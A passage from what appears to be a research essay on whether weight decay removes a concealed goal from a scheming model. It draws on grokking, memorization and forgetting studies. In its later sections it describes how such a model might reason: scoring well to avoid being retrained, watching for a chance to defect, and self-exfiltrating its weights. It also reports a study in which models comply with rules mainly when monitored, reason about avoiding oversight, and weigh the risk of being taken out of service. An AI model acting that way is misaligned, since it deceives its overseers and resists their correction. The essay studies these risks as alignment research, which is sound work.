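| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 98.80% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 | 98.78% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 98.76% |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.163 | 98.71% |

Raising the weight decay coefficient from 0 to 1 increased the average loss by a third, but it more than doubled the loss when each distinct token had equal weight. Most of the damage was therefore to predictions of rare tokens, and a developer who watched only the average loss could easily miss it. Accuracy hardly changed, so the models became less confident about rare tokens but usually still ranked the right token first.

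The effect was small at the common weight decay coefficient of 0.1. The models went through a small dataset about 26 times and had nearly memorized it, so the result may not carry over to pretraining, where most text is new. More generally, the result suggests that strong decay can weaken a behaviour that relies on rarely triggered parameters well before the behaviour disappears.

Pinto and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect some rare tokens to be lost entirely. In a simplified model, the network learns nothing about a token that is the correct answer $n_k$ times if

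$$n_k \le \lambda_W \lambda_H N^2\,\frac{V-1}{V}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $V$ is the vocabulary size, and $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_H$ are the penalties on the output weights and the internal vectors. With a million examples and both penalties at $10^{-5}$, the network ignores any token that is the correct answer 100 times or fewer. Doubling both penalties raises the threshold to 400. But the theory assumes an L2 penalty in the loss. Under AdamW, rare gradients should counteract the decay more effectively.

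### How token rows differ from circuits

The shrunken rows in OLMoE strongly support the first premise of the shrinkage argument, that a weight without gradient shrinks. They also show that a full pretraining run can be long enough to reduce such a weight to almost nothing. They are much weaker evidence about the premise that a concealed goal's weights receive no gradient, because each input row is used only when its token appears in the input. Circuits deeper in the network usually share weights, so unrelated text may still produce gradients for a dormant circuit's weights.

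Token rows also recover more easily than circuits. Liu and colleagues continued training Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text, which contains some of the model's near-zero tokens. In this type of network, such tokens can produce gradients above $10^{30}$. On about 20% of steps, the standard gradient-clipping code overflowed and set every gradient in the batch to zero. Once the researchers clipped the embedding gradients separately, the first update moved each affected row out of the range that caused the overflow. The median norm of these rows reached about 0.01 by the end of the 1,000-step run.

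A token row can recover because the rest of the network is still intact. A dormant circuit that runs through several matrices would probably not recover so easily. As in the earlier example with two multiplied weights, each weight's gradient shrinks as the other weight shrinks. If both weights fall to $10^{-12}$, the gradients can be too small for Adam to make useful updates.

Normalization stops restoring a shrunken row to its full size once the row is small enough. RMSNorm, a common form of normalization, divides a vector by its root mean square, but it first adds a constant of about $10^{-6}$ to the mean square to avoid dividing by zero. For a row of 2,048 numbers, as in OLMoE, this constant exceeds the mean square once the row's norm falls below about 0.045. A row that starts with a norm of 0.9 gets there after four or five halvings. In an ordinary transformer, the first attention layer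 can still add information from earlier tokens, but the model has almost no information about the shrunken token itself.

### How models forget text they have trained on

A model spreads what it learns from a passage over weights that it also uses for other things, so how it forgets the passage may be a better guide to what happens to circuits than the token rows are. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) inserted questions from standard AI tests into the training text of language models and measured how much better the models did on them than on similar questions they had not seen. This advantage shrank as training continued on other text.

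Much of the work used a model with 124 million parameters. Training text was measured in units of 2.5 billion tokens, about 20 per parameter. The second unit included the questions, some of them 144 times. After one more unit of ordinary text, the model was still clearly more accurate on these questions than on unseen ones. After five more, it was no more accurate on them than on unseen ones.

To isolate the role of weight decay, Bordt and colleagues continued training the model from its state after the second unit with four decay coefficients, including 1 and 0.1. They compared the remaining advantage, measured by the loss, with the cumulative decay. Stronger decay led to faster forgetting. Showing the process took between 120 steps in the fastest case and 62,500 steps with a coefficient of 0.1. In all four cases, the advantage disappeared faster than expected from the cumulative decay alone.

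They also report that models forget even without weight decay. Updates from new text can overwrite what earlier text left in the same weights, which doesn't happen to a token row that receives no gradient. Forgetting may also be fast because decay compounds when a signal passes through several matrices. For this kind of information, the half-life formula is closer to an upper limit on how long the original updates matter than to an estimate of when the model will forget.

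The results for a larger model were similar. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained copy of OLMo-7B and trained it on questions from four tests, using each question four times. Its accuracy on the tests rose by an average of 17 percentage points. After 25,000 more steps on ordinary text, 87% of this gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points. Weight decay with a coefficient of 0.1 and a constant learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ would remove only about 53% of an unused weight in the same number of steps.

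Bordt and colleagues used the cumulative decay to estimate forgetting in full training runs. They calculate that updates from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training have decayed to almost nothing by the end, as have those from the first 10% of Llama 3 405B's, assuming a coefficient of 0.1. They conclude that the models have probably forgotten the text from those periods. They did not test this directly, and they acknowledge that early text can still affect the final model by influencing what it learns later. Their experiments also cover only test questions, and the results might differ for random strings or other unique information.

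A concealed goal differs from a forgotten test question if later training keeps reinforcing it. In the same experiments, questions spread evenly over the whole run left a stronger trace than questions concentrated near the end. When the researchers switched from new text to repeated training on the same 100 million tokens, the forgetting stopped before the advantage had disappeared. Such a goal could therefore form early and survive a long pretraining run, even after the updates that first created it had decayed.

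## What grokking experiments show about weight decay and competing circuits

Weight decay is the only part of training that affects the unused token rows. Grokking experiments show how it acts when a network contains two circuits that both give the right answers on the training data. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and fails on all others. Thousands of steps later, it begins to answer the others correctly too. Its training accuracy is perfect throughout this delay, so the change cannot come from correcting mistakes on the training data.

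### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied grokking in a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the type of network used in language models. Its task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, so the answer is 37. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay coefficient of 1, which gives a half-life of 693 steps. Each step used all the training pairs, so one epoch (a full pass through the training data) was one step.

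After grokking, the network no longer relies on memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues worked out its method from the weights. It turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles, and compares the result with the angle of every possible answer. This works because angles wrap around in the same way as remainders, just as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The score, or logit, for a possible answer $c$ is roughly

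$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\Big)$$

where $k$ runs over a few "key frequencies" and each $\alpha_k$ is a positive number. In the main network, the key frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the correct answer, every cosine equals 1. If every $\alpha_k$ were 1, the correct answer would score 5 and the next number up would score about −2. With a single frequency of 1, the same two scores would be 1 and 0.998, which are much harder to tell apart.

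Nanda and colleagues used the key frequencies to measure the two circuits separately. They computed the "restricted loss" from only the part of the scores at those frequencies, which shows how well the general circuit would perform alone. For the "excluded loss", they removed that part and measured the loss on the training data, which shows how well memorization would perform alone.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Training loss | Test loss |
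|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | falls | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | begins to fall | rises | flat | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | low | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network switched from memorizing to a general method over 8,000 epochs while its training loss stayed flat. Test performance stayed poor even after the general circuit had formed, because the memorizing circuit still added wrong scores on unseen pairs. Test performance jumped only once that circuit had faded. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, so Nanda and colleagues attribute both phases to weight decay.

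Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay. In a typical run the excluded loss never rose, so the network kept relying on memorization. Some networks did generalize when the researchers replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They also state that stronger decay made grokking faster, but the times they list, about 3,000 epochs with a coefficient of 0.3 and 20,000 with 3.0, contradict this and appear to be swapped.

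### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes a reason why a network would replace a method that already works. The usual loss for such tasks keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, so even a network with perfect accuracy can lower its loss by producing larger scores. Larger scores require larger weights, but weight decay shrinks the weights. The paper calls one circuit more efficient than another if it produces larger scores at the same parameter norm. The loss strengthens the more efficient circuit more, and weight decay weakens it less.

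They argue that grokking occurs when the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing circuit but slower to learn. They illustrated this with a simulation of two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorizing, in which training could scale each table's outputs up or down. When the general table had a parameter norm of 1 and the memorizing table had a norm of 2, grokking occurred if the general table was slower to learn. If both were equally fast, test loss fell without a delay. If the general table had a norm of 4, its outputs never grew. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but it doesn't show that real networks meet them.

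Varma and colleagues tested a prediction about dataset size in real networks. A general circuit should need the same norm however many training examples there are, since it already gives correct answers on new ones, while a memorizing circuit should need a larger norm because it has to store each new example. They trained one-layer transformers that had only one of the circuits. To get purely memorizing networks, they gave every training example a random answer. To get purely general ones, they used large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the size of the scores came from the circle method. The norm needed for a given score rose with dataset size in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the general ones. Efficiency also varied considerably with the random starting weights, and some memorizing circuits were more efficient than the general ones.

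If the memorizing circuit needs smaller weights than the general one on small datasets and larger weights on large ones, there should be a critical dataset size at which the two need equally large weights. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method returns to memorizing when trained further on a dataset below that size. To test this, they took a network that had learned from all 12,769 pairs and continued training it on a small subset. The network's general method already answered every pair in the subset correctly. But when the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%.

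The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the final test accuracy after ungrokking. Varma and colleagues' theory predicts this, because doubling the coefficient doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the same circuit still has the smaller penalty. Stronger decay should only speed up the change. Nanda and colleagues explain some of their results differently. Their networks for addition modulo 53 never generalized with a coefficient of 1 but did with 5, and they suggest that stronger decay was needed to favour the general solution. On Varma and colleagues' theory, the networks with weaker decay may just have needed more time.

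Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about evenly matched. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs to look for "semi-grokking", a delayed rise to middling test accuracy. At least 6 of the 200 clearly showed it at the end of training. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for a long time before generalizing fully. The theory allowed for semi-grokking but did not strictly imply it, so these runs support the theory less than the ungrokking results do.

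### When the cheaper circuit takes over

A short calculation shows when weight decay should leave both circuits in place and when it should leave only one. Suppose two circuits give identical scores on the training data, so that only their combined output affects the loss. Let their outputs be $a$ and $b$, with $a + b = S$. If a circuit multiplies a signal by $k$ weights in series, scaling each weight by $s$ scales the output by $s^k$. An output of $a$ therefore needs weights $a^{1/k}$ times as large as an output of 1 does, and their sum of squares is $a^{2/k}$ times as large. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the sums of squares the circuits need for an output of 1, weight decay favours the split that minimizes

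$$C_1 a^{2/k} + C_2 b^{2/k}$$

For example, let $C_1 = 1$, $C_2 = 4$ and $S = 10$. The table gives the total cost for different splits.

| Output of the cheaper circuit | Cost at $k = 1$ | Cost at $k = 2$ | Cost at $k = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 40 | 12.65 |
| 0.1 | 392 | 39.7 | 12.90 |
| 0.6 | 354 | 38.2 | 13.04 |
| 5 | 125 | 25 | 11.18 |
| 8 | 80 | 16 | 8.49 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 3.16 |

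At $k = 1$, the total weight decay penalty is lowest when $C_1 a = C_2 b$, so each circuit's share of the output is inversely proportional to its coefficient $C$. Here the shares are 8 and 2. The circuit with the larger coefficient survives because the penalty grows with the square of output, so its first few units of output add very little penalty.

At $k = 2$, the weight decay penalty is $a + 4b$. Moving one unit of output to the more efficient circuit always reduces the penalty by 3, so that circuit ends up producing all of the output.

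Above $k = 2$, the cost has a hump. At $k = 4$, a network that relies entirely on the dearer circuit has a cost of 12.65, and moving a little output to the cheaper one raises it. The cost starts to fall only once the cheaper circuit supplies about 6% of the output. Each pure solution is therefore a local minimum, and the dearer circuit can persist if it was there first. The top of the hump is at

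$$\frac{a}{b} = \Big(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\Big)^{k/(k-2)}$$

If $k = 4$ and one circuit incurs a weight decay penalty only 10% larger than another's for the same output, the circuit with the smaller penalty must already supply about 45% of the output before decay favours it. A slightly smaller penalty may therefore not be enough for a circuit to displace an established one.

The hump arises because the loss gradient on each weight in a circuit is proportional to the product of the other $k-1$ weights. If all of a circuit's weights are of size $s$, the gradient is proportional to $s^{k-1}$, while the effect of weight decay is proportional to $s$. When $k$ is above 2 and $s$ is small enough, decay is stronger than the gradient, and the new circuit shrinks before it can become useful.

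These results agree with a theorem that Varma and colleagues prove. Let $P$ be the parameter norm a circuit needs for an output of 1, so $C = P^2$. At the lowest possible total loss, all the output comes from the circuit with the smallest $P$ if $k \ge 2$. If $k < 2$, each circuit's output is proportional to $P^{-2k/(2-k)}$. At $k = 1$ this is $1/P^2$, or $1/C$, as above. The theorem lets the total output vary, but the split is the same because the network must still produce the best total with the smallest possible parameter norm. The theorem covers only the global minimum, so it doesn't establish whether training gets there from a network that already relies on the circuit with the larger $P$.

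The number of layers does not reliably predict which case applies. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, a signal passes through more than two matrices in series, yet the general circuit replaced the memorizing one. The general circuit may have had some initial strength from the random starting weights, or it may have shared weights with the memorizing circuit. AdamW could also have helped, since a small but consistent gradient can offset its decay. Both the calculation and the theorem assume an L2 penalty, under which small gradients do less to offset the decay.

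Some of Varma and colleagues' other measurements look more like the stable mixtures expected below $k = 2$. When they continued training general networks on datasets of different sizes, the ratio of the two circuits' scores varied smoothly over six orders of magnitude. They caution that their measure tends to overestimate the general circuit and underestimate the memorizing one.

Some evidence also suggests that the starting point affects which circuit survives. Networks that had already grokked reached a test accuracy of about 0.7 after further training on only 800 to 1,000 pairs. A network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to reach similar accuracy. With small datasets, networks that started with the general circuit also ended with lower training loss than networks that started from random weights. Training from scratch had therefore settled on a worse solution even though a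 better one existed. This could be because a hump in the training objective separates the two solutions, or because the general circuit is hard to find at all.

### Decay strong enough to override the loss

Very strong weight decay can remove a circuit that still lowers the training loss. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 97, using half of all pairs, and replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones. A network can reproduce those random answers only by memorizing them. The researchers could identify the memorizing neurons because their weights, unlike those of the generalizing neurons, are not periodic. When they deleted the memorizing neurons from a trained network, it no longer reproduced the corrupted answers but still did well on unseen pairs.

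They trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.01, and with coefficients that give half-lives of only a few steps.

| Decay coefficient | Half-life | Corrupted training answers | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no decay | memorized | correct |
| 5 | 14 steps | partly memorized | correct |
| 15 | 4 steps | not memorized | correct |
| 20 | 3 steps | not memorized | random guessing |

With a weight decay coefficient of 15, the memorizing neurons almost disappeared. The network gave the true answers for the corrupted examples, so its training accuracy was only about 65%. Those neurons had been lowering the training loss, but by too little to offset the weight decay on them. This process differs from those in the shrinkage and replacement arguments, because the neurons received gradients and removing them changed the training behaviour. It also required a coefficient 150 times the usual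 0.1 for language models.

With a weight decay coefficient of 20, the network learned the general method and then lost it as its weights shrank toward zero. Doshi and colleagues saw this collapse only with adaptive optimizers such as Adam and with activation functions like the square, whose output changes little near zero. It did not occur in their ReLU networks, so it is probably not good evidence of what strong decay would do to a language model.

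Other forms of regularization do not always remove the memorizing neurons. Dropout had an effect similar to that of weight decay, but batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output across a batch, mostly reduced the memorizing neurons' outputs. These neurons remained in the weights even when the network no longer reproduced the corrupted answers. A circuit's lack of influence on the output is therefore weak evidence that training has erased it.

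### Grokking without weight decay

Several experiments have produced grokking without weight decay, so decay is not necessary for it. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, attribute many failures to grok to rounding errors. *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) describes the problem, called softmax collapse. As the network becomes more confident, the gradient for the correct answer's score incorrectly rounds to zero. For example, the correct answer might score 25 points higher than each of the 112 others. Softmax takes the exponential of each score, and if these are scaled so that the correct answer's is 1, the others add up to about $1.6\times10^{-9}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 plus this amount rounds to 1, so the computed probability of the correct answer is exactly 1 and the gradient for its score is zero.

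Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. Networks using this version, called StableMax, grokked on common test tasks without regularization and without the usual rapid fall in weight norm. On this account, weight decay might help partly by keeping scores small enough for learning to continue. If so, Nanda and colleagues' networks without decay may have stalled because of rounding, and their failure to grok would be weaker evidence about which circuit decay favours.

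Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, report grokking without weight decay in networks that learned from another network. They first trained a teacher network on arithmetic modulo 113 until it grokked, then trained student networks on arithmetic modulo 107 to match both the teacher's output probabilities and the correct answers. The students generalized after training on only 20% of the input pairs, even without weight decay and while their weight norms rose. Without a teacher, networks trained on the same amount of data failed to generalize even after 30,000 iterations.

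Singh and colleagues conclude that their results disprove the need for a falling norm. That seems right, but the results are weaker evidence against circuit efficiency. The theory compares the weight norms two circuits need to produce the same output, whereas the total norm can rise without decay simply because larger scores lower the loss. The teacher's probabilities also contain information about the general method, so the training loss may have favoured the general circuit. When Singh and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs without a teacher, networks with weight decay grokked, while networks without it had not after 15,000 iterations. All of these networks used StableMax, which suggests that decay does more than prevent rounding errors, although the networks without decay might have grokked in a longer run.

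Varma and colleagues already knew that grokking can occur without weight decay and called this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They argue that it makes the explanation incomplete rather than incorrect. They suggest that gradient descent may also favor efficient circuits, and that the speed of grokking may depend on the sum of this bias and the effect of weight decay. This would explain why grokking is slower with less decay but does not always stop without it. The reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an unmeasured bias could explain almost any case of grokking without decay.

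Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, supports the narrower claim that decay speeds up the change. Across 384 configurations of small networks, the time to generalize was roughly proportional to

$$D^{-2.04}\,\lambda^{-0.64}\,\eta^{-0.50}\,H^{-0.27}$$

where $D$ is the amount of data, $\lambda$ the decay coefficient, $\eta$ the learning rate and $H$ the width of the network. Doubling the coefficient cut the time by about a third, while doubling the data cut it by about three quarters. The formula explained 73% of the variation.

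Weight decay may also help a network keep the general method it has learned. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that test accuracy can fall if training continues long after grokking. In one type of network, adding weight decay made this fall smaller. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes a similar late collapse in transformers.

### Why grokking mainly supports the replacement argument

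In ordinary grokking, the memorizing circuit is still in use when it starts to fade. Early in training, it is almost solely responsible for the correct answers on the training data. If weight decay weakened it before anything else could replace it, the loss would rise and the gradient would restore it. It fades because another circuit produces the same answers with a smaller norm. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* summarizes a similar theoretical account by Musat (2025), in which weight decay moves the network among zero-loss solutions toward those with a smaller norm.

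Grokking is therefore evidence that the process in the replacement argument can happen, since decay can help replace one internal method with another while every training answer stays correct. The replacement requires an alternative that training can find and that produces the same answers with smaller weights. Whether one goal can replace another in this way is a separate question. In ungrokking, the network switched from a correct general method to memorization on a small dataset, so the method that needs smaller weights need not be the one that generalizes better.

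The evidence for the shrinkage argument is weaker. Late in the cleanup phase, the general circuit produces nearly all of the output, so the gradient does less and less to maintain the memorizing circuit, and its decline begins to resemble simple shrinkage. But by then the general circuit has already made it redundant. Varma and colleagues also describe a run in which both circuits grew stronger between epochs 200 and 1,500 while the total norm fell, and they suggest that training was removing irrelevant parameters. At their usual half-life of 693 steps, a completely unused weight would shrink to about 27% of its value over that period, so the fall in norm is roughly what the shrinkage argument would predict. However, they did not track those parameters individually.

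*MINAR* (2026) reports a related effect in networks trained to carry out algorithms. After these networks had generalized, further training with L1 regularization, which penalizes the absolute size of weights, pruned connections from the general circuit, and the smaller circuit was still sufficient for the task. This suggests that regularization can remove surplus parts of a circuit without a competing circuit replacing it. But an L1 penalty pushes small weights toward zero as strongly as large ones and can make them exactly zero, whereas weight decay pushes less as a weight shrinks.

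### Memorization and decay in larger models

Large models probably do not contain such a clear contest between two circuits. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation of sudden grokking requires that no circuits fall between the memorizing and general ones in learning speed and efficiency. They expect the many circuits a language model needs for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on to vary widely in both. Even in small networks, the delay depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds that the range of model sizes with consistent grokking narrows as the modulus grows. At moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no sampled size showed a delay in all ten runs.

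Work on language models suggests that weight decay counteracts memorization. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models with different weight decay coefficients and found that the gap between their loss on training text and their loss on new text shrank steadily as the coefficient increased. This fits the grokking results, but faster forgetting could also shrink the gap without any general circuit taking over.

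*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) followed the Pythia models through pretraining and found that weight-decay updates worked more strongly against sequences that occurred many times in the training text than against memorized sequences that occurred rarely. The models still remembered the frequent sequences, apparently because repeated exposure offset the decay.

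*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) shows that some memorization depends on attention heads that are redundant for a language task. Deleting those heads from GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models greatly reduced how much training text the models could reproduce, but largely preserved their performance on the task. However, pretraining had left those heads in place, and the researchers removed them deliberately. None of these studies of language models shows weight decay replacing one circuit with another that does the same job.

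An unused weight halves within hundreds of steps in these experiments and within tens of thousands in large pretraining runs, but the pretraining runs are much longer. Nanda and colleagues' network generalized after about 10,000 epochs, by which time an unused weight would have halved about 14 times. It would have halved six or seven times during DeepSeek-V3's pretraining and about 38 times during OLMoE's.

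Replacement does not take a fixed number of half-lives, however. If it did, the exponents in Kataria's formula would be −1 for both the learning rate and the coefficient, but the fitted exponents are closer to −0.5. One of Varma and colleagues' networks stayed at a test accuracy of about 0.55 for 10 million epochs, or more than 14,000 half-lives at their usual settings, before it generalized fully. They suggest that the two circuits were evenly matched until training produced a more efficient one.

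In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, weight decay shrinks an unused weight by 0.1% in a single step, which is more than it usually does over thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. If one circuit replaced another during reinforcement learning, the cause would almost certainly be something other than weight decay.

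## Whether a training-gamer's goal is an unused part of the network

Premise 3 of the shrinkage argument is that no gradient opposes the decay of a concealed goal's weights. This is doubtful if the goal causes the model's good behaviour. But a training-gamer also needs to reason about its goal, and its good behaviour in training depends much more on some parts of that reasoning than on others.

### Five parts of a training-gamer's reasoning

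Imagine a model that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, while its developers train it to answer customers' questions. Its reasoning has at least five parts:

1. The content of the goal, which is paperclips and not, say, staples.
2. The goal's motivating role, which is that the model chooses its actions to serve the goal, whatever the content.
3. The inference that it should score well now, because training would otherwise change the goal.
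4. The check for a chance to defect, meaning to pursue the goal openly when nobody can stop it.
5. The plan for defecting, such as copying its own weights to another computer.

Each part relates differently to the senses of "not affecting the output" from earlier.

| Part | What it contributes in training | Sense that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A reason to score well, which many other goals would also give | Free in content |
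| Motivating role | The effort behind the good behaviour | None, or redundant if habits also produce the behaviour |
| Inference | Directs that effort toward reward | None, or rarely triggered if habits handle most cases |
| Check | Always gives the answer "not now" | Unused, if it stays firmly off and has its own weights |
| Plan | Nothing | Unused, if it has its own weights |

Carlsmith points out that schemers and other models both need detailed concepts of things like honesty, reward and human values, so a goal may need little more than a pointer to a concept the model already has. If the goal is to make paperclips, for example, the weights for the concept of paperclips stay in use because they help the model predict ordinary text that mentions them. Only the pointer that makes this concept the goal, rather than another, is free.

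The check is like the third neuron in the earlier three-neuron network. That neuron stayed off on both training inputs, so its weights could decay without changing either answer.

### A goal that produces the good behaviour

A toy policy with two weights shows why the motivating role is hard to erode. Let the quality of the model's behaviour be

$$y = g \times s$$

where $g$ is the strength of the goal and $s$ is the model's skill. Training aims for $y = 6$, with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(6-y)^2$. The weights start at $g = 2$ and $s = 3$, so the loss is zero.

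If decay multiplies both weights by 0.99, they fall to 1.98 and 2.97, and the output falls to 5.88. The gradient of the loss with respect to $g$ is $-(6-y)s$, or about −0.35, so the next update strengthens the goal. In a more skilled model, weakening the goal removes more behaviour and produces a larger gradient.

Over many steps, decay moves the two weights toward the same value, $\sqrt{6}$ (about 2.45), under both plain gradient descent and AdamW. The goal therefore ends up stronger than it started. If it had started at 6, with a skill of 1, it would have weakened to about 2.45 rather than to zero.

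To add content to the toy policy, we can replace $g$ with a vector of two numbers, one for paperclips and one for staples. The vector's length is the goal's strength. The vectors (1.2, 1.6), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all have length 2, so they produce the same behaviour. The gradient maintains the length but does not push toward any of the three directions. With plain gradient descent, the proportions do not change. AdamW gives both numbers steps of similar size, so they slowly become equal, and a goal that leaned toward staples becomes an even mix without losing strength. This is a small example of the drift between equivalent goals that the replacement argument predicts.

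### Habits that make the goal unnecessary

The toy policy is built on the assumption that good behaviour always requires the goal. But a model might come to behave well without using its goal, much as a person who has done a job for years doesn't usually think about why they took it.

If goals and abilities are as entangled as Carlsmith suspects, a training-gamer might rely mostly on habits for particular contexts, such as running the tests before submitting code. It would also have an explicit goal, but would need it only when the habits conflict or don't apply.

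One of Carlsmith's examples is an animal rights activist who works at a factory farm for decades to donate the earnings, while a machine adjusts the activist's brain to make the work more efficient. Carlsmith suspects the activist would become much less sensitive to the animals nearby, but he can imagine enough of the original values surviving for the donation to happen. On most days, the work wouldn't require any thought about the donation.

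Training may also favour habits for a reason that doesn't depend on weight decay. A schemer has to work out that scoring well serves its long-term goal and look for chances to defect. Carlsmith argues that this extra reasoning could reduce performance, especially under time pressure. If so, the gradient would push the model to skip it.

A habit can be added to the toy policy with a third weight, $h$:

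$$y = gs + ch$$

Here $c$ is the amount of good behaviour that one unit of habit produces. The table shows where the policy settles when the output is about 6 and decay is weak.

| Efficiency of the habit | Optimizer | Behaviour from the goal | Behaviour from the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 1$ | Plain gradient descent | 5 | 1 |
| $c = 1$ | AdamW | 4 | 2 |
| $c = 3$ | Plain gradient descent | 0 | 6 |
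| $c = 3$ | AdamW | 1.9 | 4.1 |

With plain gradient descent, an efficient habit removes the goal completely. When $g$ and $s$ are equal, their squares add up to $2gs$, so each unit of behaviour from the goal adds 2 to the sum of squares, however little of the goal is left. The last unit of behaviour from the habit adds only about 1.3. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, by Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, studies how decay affects attention layers, which also contain weights that multiply each other. A low-rank matrix acts along only a few directions, so the effect in the title is the same one on a larger scale, with whole products of weights disappearing.

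Under AdamW, the goal keeps about a third of its influence even when the habit is efficient. All three weights receive gradients from the same error, and AdamW rescales those gradients to similar sizes, so the weights end up equal. This result depends on the three gradients being equally consistent, which is doubtful if the goal matters in only a few episodes.

### How often the model consults its goal

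The outcome for a real model depends on how often the goal makes a difference in training. Three cases cover most of the range.

If the model uses its goal in every episode, premise 3 is false for the motivating role and the inference. Weight decay can still weaken the goal as long as a weaker one produces the same behavior. For example, a model that only has to prefer high reward to low reward may keep choosing high reward as the goal weakens, until it begins to make mistakes. The gradient then stops the decline at the weakest level that still produces the right choices.

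Suppose the goal matters in only one episode in a thousand, and each training step uses 1,000 episodes. The relevant episode always contributes a gradient of 1 toward a larger weight. Each of the others contributes a gradient of 1 in a random direction, because the same weight has other uses. Averaged over the batch, the consistent part is 0.001 and the random part is typically $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.032, so the ratio is about 0.03. Under AdamW, a ratio of 0.002 is enough to maintain a weight of 0.02 against decay, so the goal would easily persist. With four episodes per step, the ratio would be exactly 0.002, the minimum required.

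This calculation assumes that a weaker goal leads to lower reward. Many reinforcement learning methods compare several attempts at the same task and get no gradient if all of them score equally. The goal may therefore have to weaken enough to lower the scores of some attempts before training restores it.

If the model never uses its goal, premise 3 is true for any weights that serve only the goal. But by the earlier estimates, a goal that the model stops using during reinforcement learning would remain almost intact unless the developers went back to something like pretraining.

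In this last case, the model is no longer strictly a training-gamer, because its goal no longer explains its good behaviour. It now behaves well out of habit, and its goal is dormant. Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for a model that used to be a training-gamer. If that model's habits carry over to deployment, the dormant goal may never affect what it does.

### Signs of use in trained models

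*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about whether reinforcement learning makes a model use its goal more or less. The researchers trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 to have the goal of helping as many people as possible over time. The training also covered how oversight works but included no examples of scheming. They then placed the model in three environments where a company rule limited how much it could help. In the sales environment, for example, the rule was to push a paid plan on customers who needed only the free one.

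The reward depended on task quality and compliance with the rule, and every training episode included a sign that someone was monitoring the session. The researchers then measured the difference between the model's compliance rates with and without monitoring. They also measured how often, in monitored episodes, the model reasoned about compliance as a way to avoid the consequences of oversight.

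| Rule | Compliance gap before training | Gap after | Reasoning about oversight before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the paid plan | 0.10 | 0.95 | 11% | 99–100% |
| Skip type errors for free users | 0.01 | 0.61 | 2% | 97–99% |
| Withhold answers on sensitive topics | 0.18 | 0.43 | 26% | 92–99% |

In one example from before reinforcement learning, the model weighs the harm of overcharging a nonprofit against the loss to every future visitor if the company takes the assistant out of service. That passage shows the goal's content, its motivating role and the inference. Training then made this kind of reasoning more common, contrary to what premise 3 would suggest. However, the percentages come from an AI classifier that the researchers have not yet checked against human labels. The classifier also flags reasoning about oversight, which may not always mention the goal.

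The same experiment also shows signs of habits taking over. In the environment with sensitive topics, the gap shrank in all four runs when training continued past the normal stopping point, as the model began to comply without monitoring too. By step 18, the gap was 0.33 in one run and 0.06 or less in the other three. But in the sales environment, it stayed at 1.00 in three of the four runs and fell only from 0.91 to 0.82 in the fourth.

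Weight decay can't explain the shrinking gap. Each run had only 20 steps, and even with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, 20 steps would shrink a weight by only 0.2%. The gradient updates must have spread the compliant behavior. The results also don't show whether the goal faded, because a model could comply everywhere and still have the goal.

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues also found that models can behave similarly with different motives. They repeated the sales experiment on another model, Qwen3.8-27B, and examined the reasoning from two runs with similar compliance gaps. An AI judge attributed 95–98% of the compliant episodes in one run to concern for future users, but 79–81% of those in the other to simply following the policy. This is some evidence that the reward did not determine the motive.

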